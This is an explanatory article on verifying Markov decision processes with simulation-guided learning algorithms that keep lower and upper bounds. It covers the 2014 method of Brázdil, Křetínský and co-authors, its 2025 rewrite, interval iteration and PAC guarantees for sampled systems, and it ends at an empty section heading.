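# Learning-based verification of Markov decision processes: the 2014 method of Jan Křetínský and co-authors, and what followed

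## Computing the best chance of reaching a goal, with a known error

A Markov decision process (MDP) is a mathematical model of a system that moves from state to state, partly by choice and partly by chance. Computer scientists use MDPs to describe wireless protocols that wait a random time before resending, robots with unreliable sensors, and machines whose parts can fail. In probabilistic model checking, a program computes the highest or lowest probability that some event ever happens in such a model. Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues (2014), in *Verification of Markov Decision Processes using Learning Algorithms*, showed how to compute this probability by simulating the model, using the results of earlier runs to steer later ones towards the parts that matter. Their algorithms keep a lower and an upper bound on the answer throughout, so the user knows how large the error can be.

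### A robot that sometimes misses

*Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (Brázdil, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2025), the longer journal version of that paper, introduces MDPs with the example of a robot on a grid. A command to move east usually works, but sometimes the navigation fails and the robot ends up one square to the north.

Adding probabilities makes this a complete MDP. The robot starts on square A, with a research site directly to the east. Moving east takes it to the site with probability 0.9 and to square B, north of A, with probability 0.1. From B, it can drive south or slide down a slope. Driving south returns it to A with probability 0.8 and tips it into a crater with probability 0.2. Sliding takes it to the site with probability 0.6 and into the crater with probability 0.4. Once the robot reaches the site or the crater, it stays there.

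Formally, an MDP consists of a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, and a probability distribution Δ(s, a) over next states for each state s and each action a available in s. Every state has at least one available action. A strategy, also called a policy or scheduler, is a rule for picking actions. Its choices may depend on the whole history and may be random. Fixing a strategy turns the MDP into a Markov chain, a purely random process in which reaching a given set of target states has a definite probability. The value V(s) is the highest such probability over all strategies when the system starts in s.

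For this kind of goal, a strategy gains nothing from memory or random choices, because some strategy that always takes the same action in the same state achieves the value. The robot has only two such strategies, since its one real decision is at B.

The values satisfy a fixed-point equation. V(s) = 1 if s is a target, and otherwise

V(s) = max over actions a of Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · V(s′), summed over next states s′.

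The value of a state is the average of its successors' values, weighted by their probabilities, under the best available action. For the robot this gives V(A) = 0.9 + 0.1 · V(B) and V(B) = max(0.8 · V(A), 0.6). The solution is V(A) ≈ 0.978 and V(B) ≈ 0.783, so at B the robot should go back south and try again.

Strictly, V is the smallest solution of the equation, which can have others. The crater's only action leads back to the crater, so its equation is V(crater) = V(crater), which any number satisfies. The smallest solution gives the crater its correct value, 0. Larger groups of states in which a system can circle forever, called end components, cause the same problem less obviously.

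### Why so many questions become reachability questions

Much of verification reduces to computing the maximum probability of reaching a target. If the targets are failure states, this maximum is the worst-case probability of failure. One minus it is the guaranteed minimum probability of staying safe, whatever choices the system makes.

Requirements about the order of events need one more step. Suppose the robot must visit the site and then return to its base. An automaton can track this with three states: site not yet visited, site visited, and base reached after the site. Pairing each state of the robot with each state of the automaton gives a larger MDP, in which the requirement is to reach any pair whose automaton state is "base reached after the site". The same product construction, with a more elaborate automaton, handles any formula of linear temporal logic (LTL), a standard language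 for properties of infinite runs. According to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), the overall complexity of checking an MDP is polynomial in the size of the model but doubly exponential in the size of the formula. Long-run average rewards also reduce to variants of reachability, as Brázdil and colleagues note in the journal version.

### Linear programming and value iteration

One way to find the values is to rewrite the equation as a linear program, a problem of optimising a linear quantity under linear constraints. Each state has a variable and each action has a constraint. If a and b are the unknown values at A and B, the robot's linear program is to minimise a + b subject to a ≥ 0.9 + 0.1b, b ≥ 0.8a and b ≥ 0.6. The minimum lies exactly at the true values, and some algorithms find it in time polynomial in the size of the model.

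Value iteration, a cruder method, starts with an estimate of 1 for target states and 0 for all others. It then repeatedly replaces each state's estimate with the best weighted average of its successors' current estimates. The estimates for the robot example change as follows.

| Sweep | Estimate at A | Estimate at B | Better action at B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | slide |
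| 2 | 0.96 | 0.72 | south |
| 3 | 0.972 | 0.768 | south |
| 4 | 0.9768 | 0.7776 | south |

After n sweeps, the estimate is exactly the highest probability of reaching the target within n steps. This is why the best choice at B changes. With one step left, only the slope can reach the target, but with two or more, going back gives a better chance. The estimates therefore rise towards the value without exceeding it, and in general reach it only in the limit.

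In practice, linear programming often performs worse than value iteration once a model has more than a few thousand states, according to Brázdil and colleagues, although theory favours linear programming because value iteration can need exponentially many sweeps. The widely used model checkers PRISM and Storm both run variants of value iteration by default. Haddad and Monmege (2016), in *Interval Iteration Algorithm for MDPs and IMDPs*, say that value iteration is easy to implement and uses little memory.

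The most thorough comparison so far, by Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms*, supports the tool builders' preference. They ran two model checkers with ten linear programming solvers, several of them commercial, and found that linear programming was almost always slower than the alternatives. Linear programming is exact in theory, but most solvers compute with rounded floating-point numbers, which can make their results wrong. In one family of models built to be hard, the true maximum probability is 2/3. With default settings, the commercial solver Gurobi returned the correct value up to size 18 but about 1/2 for larger models. Computing with exact fractions avoids such errors but takes longer.

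### When to stop

Value iteration only approaches the answer, so it needs a stopping rule. The usual rule is to stop once a sweep changes no estimate by more than a chosen threshold, but this does not guarantee that the estimates are close to the answer.

Suppose a system has a start state, a goal and a dead end. At each step from the start state, it stays put with probability 1 − p, moves to the goal with probability p/2, and moves to the dead end with probability p/2. It eventually reaches the goal or the dead end with equal probability, so the value is 1/2. If p and the stopping threshold are both 0.000001, the first sweep raises the estimate from 0 to p/2 = 0.0000005. That change is below the threshold, so the program stops and reports 0.0000005, which is a millionth of the correct value.

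Each later sweep would have added 1 − p times as much as the one before, which is only slightly less. All the remaining increments together would therefore come to (1 − p)/p times the latest change, here nearly a million times as much. A small change shows that progress is slow, but the computation may be almost finished or may have barely begun. Measuring the change relative to the current estimate helps only a little. With the same threshold, the computation then runs for about 693,000 steps and stops near 0.25.

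Other fields that use MDPs mostly avoid the problem because they discount the future, so a reward one step later counts for a fixed fraction less. Each increment is then smaller than the last by at least that fraction, which limits the sum of the remaining increments and gives a safe stopping rule. Discounting makes little sense when the question is whether a system ever fails. A safe number of sweeps can also be calculated in advance for an undiscounted model, but it grows exponentially and is far larger than most models need.

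This mistake has occurred in real tools. Haddad and Monmege built a 21-state chain that starts in the middle. At each step the system either moves towards one of the two ends or, with probability 1/2, falls back to the middle. By symmetry, the chance of finishing at a given end is 1/2. With a threshold of 0.001, PRISM stopped after 10 steps and returned 0.000977; with the relative rule, it stopped after 780 steps and returned 0.198. Both times it indicated that the computation had converged. Baier, Klein and colleagues tried a 41-state example of the same kind in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker* (2017). The correct answer was 0.5, but PRISM returned about 0.194 and another checker, MRMC, returned 0. They also found inaccurate results on standard benchmarks.

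The cure is a second estimate that starts too high. In the one-state example, let the upper bound U begin at 1 and the lower bound L at 0, and update both in the same way. After n steps

L = 1/2 − (1 − p)^n / 2 and U = 1/2 + (1 − p)^n / 2,

so the gap between them is (1 − p)^n. After a million steps the bounds are still only about 0.316 and 0.684, and anyone can see that the computation has some way to go. Closing the gap to 0.000001 takes about 13.8 million steps. The upper bound has not made value iteration any faster. It has made the error visible, and a program can safely stop once U − L at the initial state falls below the required precision ε. The 2014 authors and Haddad and Monmege arrived at this remedy independently; the version that sweeps the whole model with both bounds goes by the name interval iteration.

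### Models too large to store

Even with sound bounds, ordinary value iteration needs an estimate for every state the model might reach, and a model of ten components with ten states each can have ten billion states. Value iteration can handle far larger models than linear programming can, but Brázdil and colleagues judge that systems with more than a few million states are still too large for it, because the computation runs out of both time and memory.

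Much of that storage may be unnecessary. Suppose the system enters some region with probability at most 0.000001 under every strategy. Then nothing inside the region can change the answer at the initial state by more than 0.000001, so a program can leave the states there at the trivial bounds 0 and 1. Bounds can also rule out actions. Once the robot's lower bound for driving south from B exceeds its upper bound for the slope, the best strategy no longer depends on what lies at the bottom of the slope.

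Value iteration doesn't have to update every state in each sweep. A program can update some states often and others rarely. Brázdil and colleagues make this freedom central to their approach, but when a program updates states at different rates, and never updates some of them, it is no longer clear whether the estimates converge. With correct lower and upper bounds, the program can at least measure its progress by the gap between them.

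### The 2014 paper and its 2025 rewrite

The 2014 paper combines the two ideas. Its eight authors, in alphabetical order, were Tomáš Brázdil of Masaryk University in Brno; Krishnendu Chatterjee and Martin Chmelík of IST Austria; Vojtěch Forejt of Oxford; Jan Křetínský, then also at IST Austria; Marta Kwiatkowska of Oxford; David Parker of Birmingham; and Mateusz Ujma of Oxford. The paper does not list their individual contributions. They posted a first version in February 2014 and published the paper that November in the proceedings of ATVA, a conference on automated verification.

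Křetínský and his co-authors stated that they wanted to avoid exploring the whole state space. They borrowed from planning and reinforcement learning, where programs commonly learn about an MDP by simulating runs through it. Each run starts in the initial state and updates the lower and upper bounds, L and U, for the states and actions it visits. The current bounds guide the choice of the next run, and the computation ends when the gap between them at the initial state is smaller than ε. Earlier learning methods of this sort had usually relied on discounting or restricted the shape of the model. The 2014 team wanted bounds for arbitrary MDPs and for events with no time limit.

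The paper treats two settings, which differ in how much the program can find out about the system and therefore in what it can guarantee. With complete information, the program can look up the transition probabilities, as when an engineer has written the model in a modelling language. It can generate states as the simulation reaches them, without building the whole model first. The resulting bounds are certain to be correct.

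With limited information, the program can only observe the current state and the available actions, choose an action, and observe the next state. It must also be given upper limits on the number of states and the number of actions in any state, and a positive lower bound on the non-zero transition probabilities. Because samples can be unrepresentative, the guarantee here is probably approximately correct (PAC). The user chooses an error probability δ, and with probability at least 1 − δ the program stops with correct bounds less than ε apart.

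The eight original authors and a ninth, Tobias Meggendorfer of Lancaster University Leipzig, published an 82-page revision in the journal *TheoretiCS* on 1 April 2025. They describe it as "a complete rewrite" that keeps only parts of the original proof strategies. It corrects errors in the 2014 paper, chiefly in the limited-information half, and turns the complete-information algorithm into a template that accepts many ways of choosing which states to update. They left out experiments and instead refer readers to the tools that grew out of the method.

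## Guided simulation when the probabilities are known

The complete-information algorithm comes from planning methods in artificial intelligence. Barto, Bradtke and Singh introduced real-time dynamic programming (RTDP) in *Learning to act using real-time dynamic-programming* (1995). RTDP simulates repeated runs from the initial state, always takes the action with the best current estimate, and applies the value-iteration update only to the states it visits. This avoids computation on states that sensible choices of action never reach. But RTDP keeps only one estimate per state, which gives no measure of how far that estimate is from the true value.

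The second estimate came from McMahan, Likhachev and Gordon (2005), in *Bounded Real-Time Dynamic Programming*. Their algorithm, BRTDP, keeps a lower and an upper bound on the expected cost of reaching a goal from a start state, and stops when the two bounds are close at the start state. It did best on problems with a small chance of a random error at every step, where nearly every state is reachable but most are very unlikely to be reached. Rival planners had to check every state that the current policy could reach. On a simulated racetrack with 21,559 states and a 1% chance of random acceleration at each step, two such planners visited every state before finishing. With well-chosen starting bounds, BRTDP visited 28% of the states and brought its bounds close together on only 10%.

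McMahan and colleagues assumed that some policy reaches the goal with probability 1 from every state, and that any policy without this property incurs infinite cost from some state. Verification problems often break both assumptions. No policy gets the robot out of the crater, and looping forever incurs no cost when only the probability of reaching the goal matters. Brázdil and colleagues dropped both assumptions and used no discounting. Their problem is easier in one respect, because a probability always lies between 0 and 1, while a cost has no obvious upper bound, and finding one for an arbitrary model can require looking at every state.

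### Three runs with the robot

The program keeps bounds L(s, a) and U(s, a) for each action a in each state s. It starts them all at 0 and 1, except that L is 1 at the goal and U is 0 at the dead end. The bounds for a state are the highest ones among its actions:

L(s) = max over a of L(s, a) and U(s) = max over a of U(s, a).

Each run starts in the initial state. The program takes an action with the highest U, breaking ties at random, and then picks a next state. It goes on until it reaches the goal or the dead end, and then works backwards along the path, replacing the bounds of each action it took with

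L(s, a) = Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · L(s′) and U(s, a) = Σ Δ(s, a)(s′) · U(s′).

Runs continue until the gap at the initial state is below ε. The "learning" consists entirely of these updates, with no neural network or other trained model.

For the robot on its grid, three runs might go as follows.

| Run | Path | L and U at A | L and U for south from B | L and U for the slope from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
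| 1 | A, site | 0.9, 1 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 2 | A, B, slope, crater | 0.96, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| 3 | A, B, south, A, site | 0.9768, 0.98 | 0.768, 0.8 | 0.6, 0.6 |

With ε = 0.01 the program stops after the third run. The true value at A, about 0.978, lies between the bounds.

In the second run the robot fell into the crater, but the bounds for the slope were still exactly 0.6, because the update averages over all possible next states with their true probabilities, regardless of which one the simulation drew. Randomness affects which states the program updates, but an unlucky run cannot make a bound wrong. Because the program updates in backward order, it lowered the upper bound at B in the third run before returning to the first visit to A, and the improvement reached A within the same run.

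If the program chose the action with the highest lower bound instead of the highest upper bound, it would fail on this model. After the second run, the lower bound is 0.6 for the slope and 0 for driving south, so the program would take the slope every time it reached B and never update the bounds for driving south. The upper bound at B would stay at 1, and the gap at A would stay at 0.04 however long the program ran.

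U(s) is the maximum of the actions' upper bounds, so it can fall only if the program updates the action, or actions, that currently attain it. When the program takes such an action, either the action's lower bound rises towards its upper bound, in which case the action really was that good, or its upper bound falls until another action has a higher one. Both are progress. Reinforcement learning researchers call this principle optimism in the face of uncertainty. It also explains why the program never returns to the slope after the second run. The slope's upper bound is then 0.6, which is always lower than the upper bound for driving south.

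After choosing an action, the simulation must pick which next state to visit, and Brázdil and colleagues implemented three rules for this. The first draws the next state at random using the model's own probabilities, as RTDP does. It seldom reaches states behind an improbable transition, even if most of the remaining uncertainty lies there. The second picks the possible next state with the largest gap between U and L. Brázdil and colleagues credit this rule to McMahan and colleagues, whose version instead drew a state with a chance proportional to its probability times its gap, so a very unlikely state was rarely drawn even if its gap was wide. The third rule, round-robin, takes each possible next state in turn. It makes this step deterministic, and with it the program is certain to finish.

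### End components

The robot in this example ends up at the site or in the crater with probability 1, whatever it does. In many other models, a system can avoid both success and failure forever, and the algorithm as described does not work for these models.

An end component consists of a set of states R and a set of actions B available in them. Every action in B leads only to states in R, and the system can get from any state in R to any other using only actions in B. A strategy that uses only these actions therefore keeps the system in R forever. The site and the crater are each an end component with a single state, and they cause no problems because their bounds are fixed from the start.

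Brázdil and colleagues illustrate the problem using two states, s and t. The only action in s leads to t. In t, one action goes back to s and the other is an exit, which reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and a dead end otherwise. Both states have value 1/2, and a single update sets both bounds for the exit to 1/2. But U(t) is the larger of 1/2 and U(s), and U(s) equals U(t). Both start at 1, so updates never lower them. The simulation also gets stuck, because going back to s always has a higher upper bound than the exit.

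Updating every state in the model would not help. For this pair, the fixed-point equation reduces to x = max(1/2, x), and every number from 1/2 to 1 solves it. The lower bounds rise from 0 to the smallest solution, which is the value, but the upper bounds start at the largest solution and stay there. McMahan and colleagues did not face this difficulty because in their problems every pass around a cycle adds to the cost.

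Collapsing the component solves this problem by replacing s and t with a single state whose only action is the exit. One update then gives U = 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 = 1/2, and the same value for L.

Collapsing an end component does not change any value, because a strategy can move between any two of its states with probability 1, and the number of steps does not matter. All its states therefore have the same value, and an exit available in one is in effect available in all. The merged state keeps every action outside B. Its value is 1 if the component contains a target state, and 0 if the component has no target and no way out.

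### Finding the components along the way

Existing algorithms for finding all the end components of a model need the whole graph of states and transitions, which the method is meant to avoid building. In the 2014 paper, Brázdil and colleagues instead look for end components during the simulation. When a run reaches a set length, the program stops it and examines the states visited so far together with their immediate successors. It treats the unvisited successors as states with no way out and applies a standard graph algorithm to this small model.

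Any component the search finds entirely among the visited states is also an end component of the full model, because the program knows every outcome of every action in those states. The program collapses the component, copies the bounds of the remaining actions to the merged state, and starts a new run from the initial state. The run length that triggers a search can change during the computation, and the authors suggest choosing it by experiment.

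The 2025 version allows any search procedure that meets two conditions. A component that the program has found may grow but must never shrink or disappear, and the program must eventually collapse every component that its runs keep entering. If a small component found early turns out to belong to a larger one, a later search collapses the larger one. Components in parts of the model that the runs stop visiting can stay as they are.

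For LTL formulas, the collapsing step changes. After the product construction, the program merges the winning end components into the goal. An end component is winning if the system can satisfy the formula by staying in it.

### Why the bounds are correct and why they meet

A short induction shows that the bounds are always correct. At the start, L ≤ V ≤ U holds everywhere. The true values satisfy the fixed-point equation, so if the bounds hold for all the next states, their weighted averages are also correct bounds. The same induction shows that L never falls and U never rises. None of this depends on how the program chooses its paths, so the bounds are correct even under a poor rule for choosing them, though L and U may then never converge to the same value.

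To guarantee termination, Brázdil and colleagues require that, if the program ran forever, it would visit the initial state infinitely often. In any state visited infinitely often, it would also have to keep taking each action that keeps attaining the highest U, and keep visiting every possible next state of those actions. Breaking ties at random and drawing the next states from the model meets this condition with probability 1. The condition allows many other rules and does not separate fast rules from slow ones. For example, choosing one state and action at random from the whole model each time also meets it with probability 1, but would be hopelessly slow.

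Suppose that the end components are gone and the condition holds, but the program never stops. Each bound moves in only one direction, so it approaches a limit. In each state, the actions with the highest U therefore have a limiting gap between their bounds. Let D be the largest such gap among the states visited infinitely often, and suppose that D is above 0. The goal and the dead end have gap 0, so neither has gap D.

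These states cannot contain an end component. If every state in the group had an action that stayed inside it, a strategy could keep the process there forever, and the group would contain an end component. So in at least one of these states, say s, every action has some chance of leading outside the group. In the limit, the gap at s is the weighted average of the gaps at the next states of one of its best-looking actions. None of those gaps is larger than D and at least one is smaller, so the average is below D, which contradicts the choice of s. Hence D is 0, and the gap at the initial state falls below ε after finitely many runs.

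For models with end components, the argument starts from the run after which the collapsed model no longer changes. Such a run exists because a finite model allows only finitely many collapses, and by then no end component remains among the states that the runs keep visiting. Termination is only almost sure, meaning that it has probability 1, because a random simulation could in principle keep missing some crucial state forever. Brázdil and colleagues point out that alternating the random runs with a fixed round-robin procedure removes this possibility.

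### Choosing a strategy from the bounds

An engineer may want a strategy as well as a number. The 2025 version shows that the strategy that guided the simulation, which takes the action with the highest U, can be the worst possible one, although the 2014 paper described it as contributing to the algorithm's output.

Suppose a state has two actions, "jump" and "wait". Jumping reaches the goal with probability 1/2 and otherwise fails. Waiting leaves the system in the same state with probability 3/4 and otherwise fails, so always waiting never reaches the goal and has value 0. One update sets both bounds for jumping to 0.5. The upper bound for waiting starts at 1 and drops to 0.75, then to 0.75 · 0.75 = 0.5625. The bounds at the state are now 0.5 and 0.5625, which differ by less than ε = 0.1, so the program stops. Its answer is correct, since the state's value is 0.5. But waiting still has the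 higher upper bound, so a strategy that follows U waits until it fails.

The lower bounds do give a reliable strategy. If all end components have been collapsed, the strategy that always takes the action with the highest L reaches the goal from a state s with probability at least L(s). Because lower bounds only rise after each update, L(s) is at most the average of L over the next states under this strategy, and therefore at most the average after any number of steps. The system eventually reaches either the goal, where L is 1, or the dead end, where L is 0, so that average tends to the probability of reaching the goal. The same argument with the inequalities reversed shows only that the strategy following U reaches the goal with probability at most U(s).

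McMahan and colleagues had already given this warning in 2005, with the upper and lower bounds swapped because they were minimising costs. In their example, one action costs 1 and leaves the state unchanged, while another costs 10 and reaches the goal with probability 0.1. Under a plausible optimistic estimate, the useless action appears to have the lower total cost, so a greedy planner repeats it for ever. Their algorithm explores using the optimistic bound but returns the best policy under the pessimistic one.

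Knowing the exact values would not be enough to choose a strategy either. In the pair s and t, going back to s has value 1/2, the same as the exit, because the exit is still available afterwards. But a strategy that always goes back never takes the exit. The action has to be chosen in the collapsed model, where the merged state offers only the exit, and the strategy then has to steer towards t to take it. Brázdil and colleagues prove only that the bounds are right, and do not formally treat how to extract strategies.

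### Updating the whole model instead

Interval iteration, which sweeps the whole model with both bounds, also has to deal with end components. Haddad and Monmege introduced it in the 2014 paper *Reachability in MDPs*. Before the sweeps begin, their method computes all the maximal end components, those not contained in a larger one. It merges each component into a single state if the component has a way out, and into the dead end if it does not, leaving the target as it is. Model checkers already searched in advance for states with value 0 or 1, but that search is not enough for maximum probabilities. It would leave the pair s and t in place, since their value is 1/2.

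Minimum reachability probabilities are easier to handle because every end component without a target state has value 0. A strategy can stay in such a component forever and never reach the target.

Haddad and Monmege also proved how fast the bounds approach each other, which the 2014 paper by Brázdil and colleagues did not. Once the components are merged, there is a number I such that, under any strategy, the system finishes within I steps with probability at least η^I, where η is the smallest positive probability in the model. The gap after n · I sweeps is therefore at most (1 − η^I)^n. With η = 0.1 and I = 10, this guarantees only that ten sweeps shrink the gap by one part in ten billion. The gap usually closes much faster in real models, but Chatterjee, JafariRaviz and colleagues (2025) report in *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* that interval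 iteration and its main successors can all need a number of updates exponential in the number of states, even for models with no choices.

The template in the 2025 journal version becomes interval iteration if every round updates everything and the search for end components returns all the maximal ones at once. If each round follows a simulated path instead, it becomes the 2014 algorithm. The proofs also cover options in between, as long as the choice of what to update and the search for end components meet their conditions.

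Two later methods are often faster than interval iteration but do not fit the guided-simulation template. One of them, optimistic value iteration, spends most of its time computing only lower bounds. When these seem to have settled, it guesses upper bounds, for instance by adding ε to each lower bound, and checks with a few more updates whether the guess is consistent. This works well on a whole model, but guided simulation needs upper bounds from the first run to choose its path.

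*Sound value iteration* derives safe bounds with little computation from the probabilities of reaching the target within k steps. These probabilities are valid only if every state has gone through the same k rounds of updates. Guided simulation does not meet this condition, because it saves work precisely where it can update some states many times and others never.

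## Guarantees when the system can only be sampled

Every update in the complete-information algorithm uses the model's exact transition probabilities. Someone testing a physical machine may not know these probabilities and may only be able to run the machine and record what it does.

When a system can only be sampled, the usual tool is statistical model checking, which estimates a probability from the share of simulated runs that succeed. It works well when the system involves no choices and the property being checked has a time limit. By a standard inequality, 18,445 runs are then enough to estimate the probability to within 0.01 with an error probability δ of 0.05, however many states the system has.

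Without a time limit, a run that has not yet succeeded might still do so later. Simulating an MDP also requires choosing actions, which some tools do at random and others by trying a sample of strategies. Both approaches give only a lower bound on the value, because an untried strategy may be better. Brázdil and colleagues presented their limited-information algorithm in 2014 as the first statistical model checking method for MDPs that works without a time limit. Jie Fu and Ufuk Topcu published another at almost the same time, but theirs requires the mixing time to be known, which measures how quickly a system settles into its long-run behaviour.

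### What the program must know in advance

*Confidence Sequences for Online Statistical Model Checking of Markov Decision Processes* (Kueffner, Meggendorfer and colleagues, 2026) uses a coin toss to explain why samples alone never give a guarantee over an unlimited horizon. Suppose someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The probability that heads eventually comes up is 1 if each toss has any positive chance of heads, and 0 if the coin has tails on both sides. A thousand tails in a row cannot show which is true, since the chance of heads might be one in a billion.

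A lower limit on the non-zero probabilities solves the problem. For example, if any coin that can land heads does so with probability at least 0.01, the chance that such a coin shows 459 tails in a row is below 0.01. Knowing which transitions exist also helps, even without their probabilities. Researchers call this the grey-box setting, and they call it the black-box setting when the program has only the lower limit.

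The 2025 version of the algorithm needs two numbers. One is an upper limit on the total number of actions, which also limits the number of states because every state has at least one action of its own. The other is a lower limit on p, the smallest probability of any transition when the program picks at random among all the actions in a state. For the robot on its grid, p is 0.1. In *PAC Statistical Model Checking for Markov Decision Processes and Stochastic Games* (2019), Ashok, Křetínský and Weininger consider this second limit a fairly light requirement. Chemists typically know bounds on reaction rates, for example, and a program can get the limit from a model in the PRISM language without building its states.

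### Waiting for enough samples

The algorithm adapts delayed Q-learning (DQL), which Strehl, Li and colleagues published in 2006. As before, each run starts in the initial state and follows the actions with the highest upper bounds. But the true transition probabilities are now unavailable, so the program has to average over the next states it samples, and a small sample could give a wrong bound.

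DQL therefore collects m samples of a state-action pair before changing its bounds. Each time it takes action a in state s and arrives in s′, it adds U(s′) to a running total for that pair, and after m samples it computes the average. If the average is more than 2h below U(s, a), where h is a small fixed step, it lowers U(s, a) to the average plus h. Otherwise it leaves the bound unchanged. It raises lower bounds in the same way. For the robot's slope, which leads to the site with probability 0.6, the average of m samples will be very close to 0.6, so the bounds move from 0 and 1 to about 0.6 − h and 0.6 + h.

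After two failed attempts in a row, the program stops collecting samples for that bound. It resumes when a bound of the same kind, upper or lower, changes anywhere in the model, since the change may affect this pair too. The program doesn't stop after one failure because some of the m samples may have been collected before the latest change.

This procedure is model-free. The program stores a fixed number of values for each state and action and never estimates the transition probabilities themselves.

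### From limited attempts to a guarantee

For a model with n states and k actions in total, Brázdil and colleagues set the constants in the 2025 version as follows:

h = (ε/2) · p^n / (3n)

K = 2k · (1 + k/h)

m = ln(8K/δ) / (2h²), rounded up.

K is the maximum number of attempts to update the upper bounds. Each successful update lowers a bound by at least h, and no bound can fall below 0, so there are at most k/h successful updates. Between two successful updates, the program makes at most two attempts per action, which gives K. The same limit holds for the lower bounds.

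By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of an attempt's m independent samples, each between 0 and 1, falls more than h below its expected value with probability at most e^(−2mh²). With m chosen to make this bound δ/(8K), the chance of even one such error over K attempts is at most δ/8.

The sampled upper bounds change while the program collects them, so they do not all come from the same distribution. The proof therefore applies Hoeffding's inequality to the true values V(s′), which never change. Unless an error occurs, the average of the sampled true values is at least V(s, a) − h. The upper bounds are at least as high as the true values. Their average plus h is therefore at least V(s, a), so the new bound is correct.

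The formula for m leads to enormous numbers. With ε = δ = 0.1, it gives these values:

| Model | h | K | Samples per pair before one attempt (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 states, 5 actions, p = 1/2 | 0.00026 | 192,010 | 122 million |
| 10 states, 12 actions, p = 1/2 | 0.0000016 | 177 million | 4.4 trillion |
| The robot: 4 states, 5 actions, p = 0.1 | 0.0000004 | 120 million | 66 trillion |

The logarithm contributes a factor of about 17 to 23. The rest comes from 1/(2h²), which has p^n squared in its denominator. That square multiplies m by 256 in the first model, by about a million in the second and by 100 million for the robot. The factor p^n reflects the worst case, a chain of n states in which a change in value at the far end reaches the start only through a series of transitions of probability p. The change shrinks to about p^n of its original size along the way, and the program has to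 detect changes that small. With p = 1/2, each additional state more than quadruples m.

### Inferring end components from long stays

The program must also identify end components statistically, because it cannot look up where an action might lead. It fixes its strategy at the start of each run. If a run lasts 2i³ steps without reaching the target or a known dead end, where i is another constant, the program treats all the actions that occurred at least i times in that run, together with their states, as an end component.

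Under a fixed strategy, a long run almost certainly enters a set of states that it never leaves, and then visits every state in that set repeatedly. It visits the states on the way there only a few times. The program then collapses the component as before. To use an exit from a collapsed component on a real system, the program takes random actions inside the component until the system reaches the state that has the exit.

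Each such discovery removes at least one action, so the program makes at most k discoveries, and i is large enough to keep the total error from this source below δ/4. For the four-state model with p = 1/2, i is about 4,200. A single run must then last about 150 billion steps before the program may treat it as stuck.

### The errors in the 2014 proof

While preparing the journal version, Brázdil and colleagues found that Lemma 16 of the 2014 paper was false. The lemma stated that the algorithm eventually follows a nearly optimal strategy. The algorithm may never do so, for the same reason that always waiting can look better than jumping when the program follows U.

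The proof treated each of a series of time intervals as a trial, which succeeded if the program took a particular action. It applied a Chernoff bound, which limits the probability that the number of successes in a series of independent trials is far from its expected value. But these trials are not independent, because taking the action in one interval can trigger an update that changes the strategy and therefore the chance of taking the same action later. Brázdil and colleagues found a similar pair of errors in the 2006 paper by Strehl and colleagues, where the proof applied Hoeffding's inequality to dependent variables at the same point. The 2014 appendix also proved its results for slightly different algorithms from those in the main text, with only a brief argument that the differences did not matter.

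The repaired proof uses the bounds directly instead of the claim about the strategy. A pair counts as converged if its bound is within 3h of the weighted average of its successors' bounds. Unless a statistical error occurs, an unconverged pair receives at most 2m more visits before its bound changes. Since upper bounds can change at most k/h times, runs visit pairs with unconverged upper bounds at most 2mk/h times in total. If the chance of reaching such a pair stayed above some positive number forever, runs would visit these pairs infinitely often, which is impossible, so the chance tends to 0. Once the upper bounds have stopped changing, the same argument applies to the lower bounds.

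When runs almost never reach an unconverged pair, the discrepancies of 3h can add up to at most 3h · n/p^n at the initial state, which equals ε/2 by the definition of h. Both bounds are then within about ε/2 of the probability that the current strategy reaches the target, and the gap between them falls below ε. Brázdil and colleagues say their argument also yields a corrected variant of the 2006 theorem.

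Křetínský and his co-authors concede that the resulting bounds are "rather impractical". They write that they aimed to show that such a guarantee is possible at all for arbitrary MDPs, using only finite runs from the initial state and no model of the transitions. They chose Hoeffding's inequality to keep the proofs simple, and suggest that sharper statistics or knowledge of the particular system would lower the bounds. However, sharper statistics alone would not remove the factor p^n from h. The experiments in the 2014 paper covered only the complete-information algorithm.

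### Learning the probabilities instead

Ashok and colleagues called the 2014 algorithm "purely theoretical". They calculated that it would need about 10^338 steps before its first update on a 272-state model of a consensus protocol.

Their own algorithm counts how often each action has led to each next state. DQL discards a batch of samples after each attempt, because the samples record bounds that may since have changed. Transition counts remain valid, so the algorithm can keep using every sample. Storing them takes more memory in principle, but little more in typical models, where each action has only a few possible outcomes.

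From N samples of an action, the program computes a cautious estimate of each transition probability by subtracting c = √(ln(1/δ′)/(2N)) from the share of samples in which the transition occurred. Here δ′ is the error probability allotted to that transition. The estimates add up to less than 1, and the program counts the missing probability as certain failure in the lower bound and as certain success in the upper bound.

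Suppose an action leads to the goal or a dead end with probability 1/2 each, and the first five samples contain one success and four failures. With δ′ = 0.1, c is about 0.48, so the dead end has probability at least 0.8 − 0.48 = 0.32, and the upper bound drops to 0.68. The bound is correct despite the unlucky sample. According to Ashok and colleagues, the 2014 algorithm would take more than a billion steps to make its first update in this example. After 500 samples, their method's interval is about 0.1 wide.

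They also recognise end components much sooner. If an action can lead out of a suspected component, the probability that N samples of that action all miss the exit is at most (1 − q)^N, where q is the smallest transition probability. With q = 1/3 and an error probability of 0.1, six samples of each action are enough.

Ashok and colleagues tested the algorithm for 30 minutes on each of 16 problems, five of them stochastic games, in which an opponent chooses some of the actions. In the grey-box setting, the bounds came within 0.01 of each other on 15 problems. In the black-box setting, they came within 0.1 on only six, and on five the program learned nothing. Even on a small model, a 41-state chain of the kind Haddad and Monmege designed to make value iteration give wrong answers, the grey-box bounds on the probability were still 0.109 and 0.987 after 30 minutes.

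Whenever the user stops this algorithm, its current interval is correct with probability at least 1 − δ, but the interval is not guaranteed to become narrow. Ashok and colleagues proved convergence only for a variant that uses more cautious estimates and an infeasibly large number of simulations. They state that it is unclear whether the fast version used in their experiments converges, and Brázdil and colleagues repeated this caveat in 2025.

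### Checking the same coin too often

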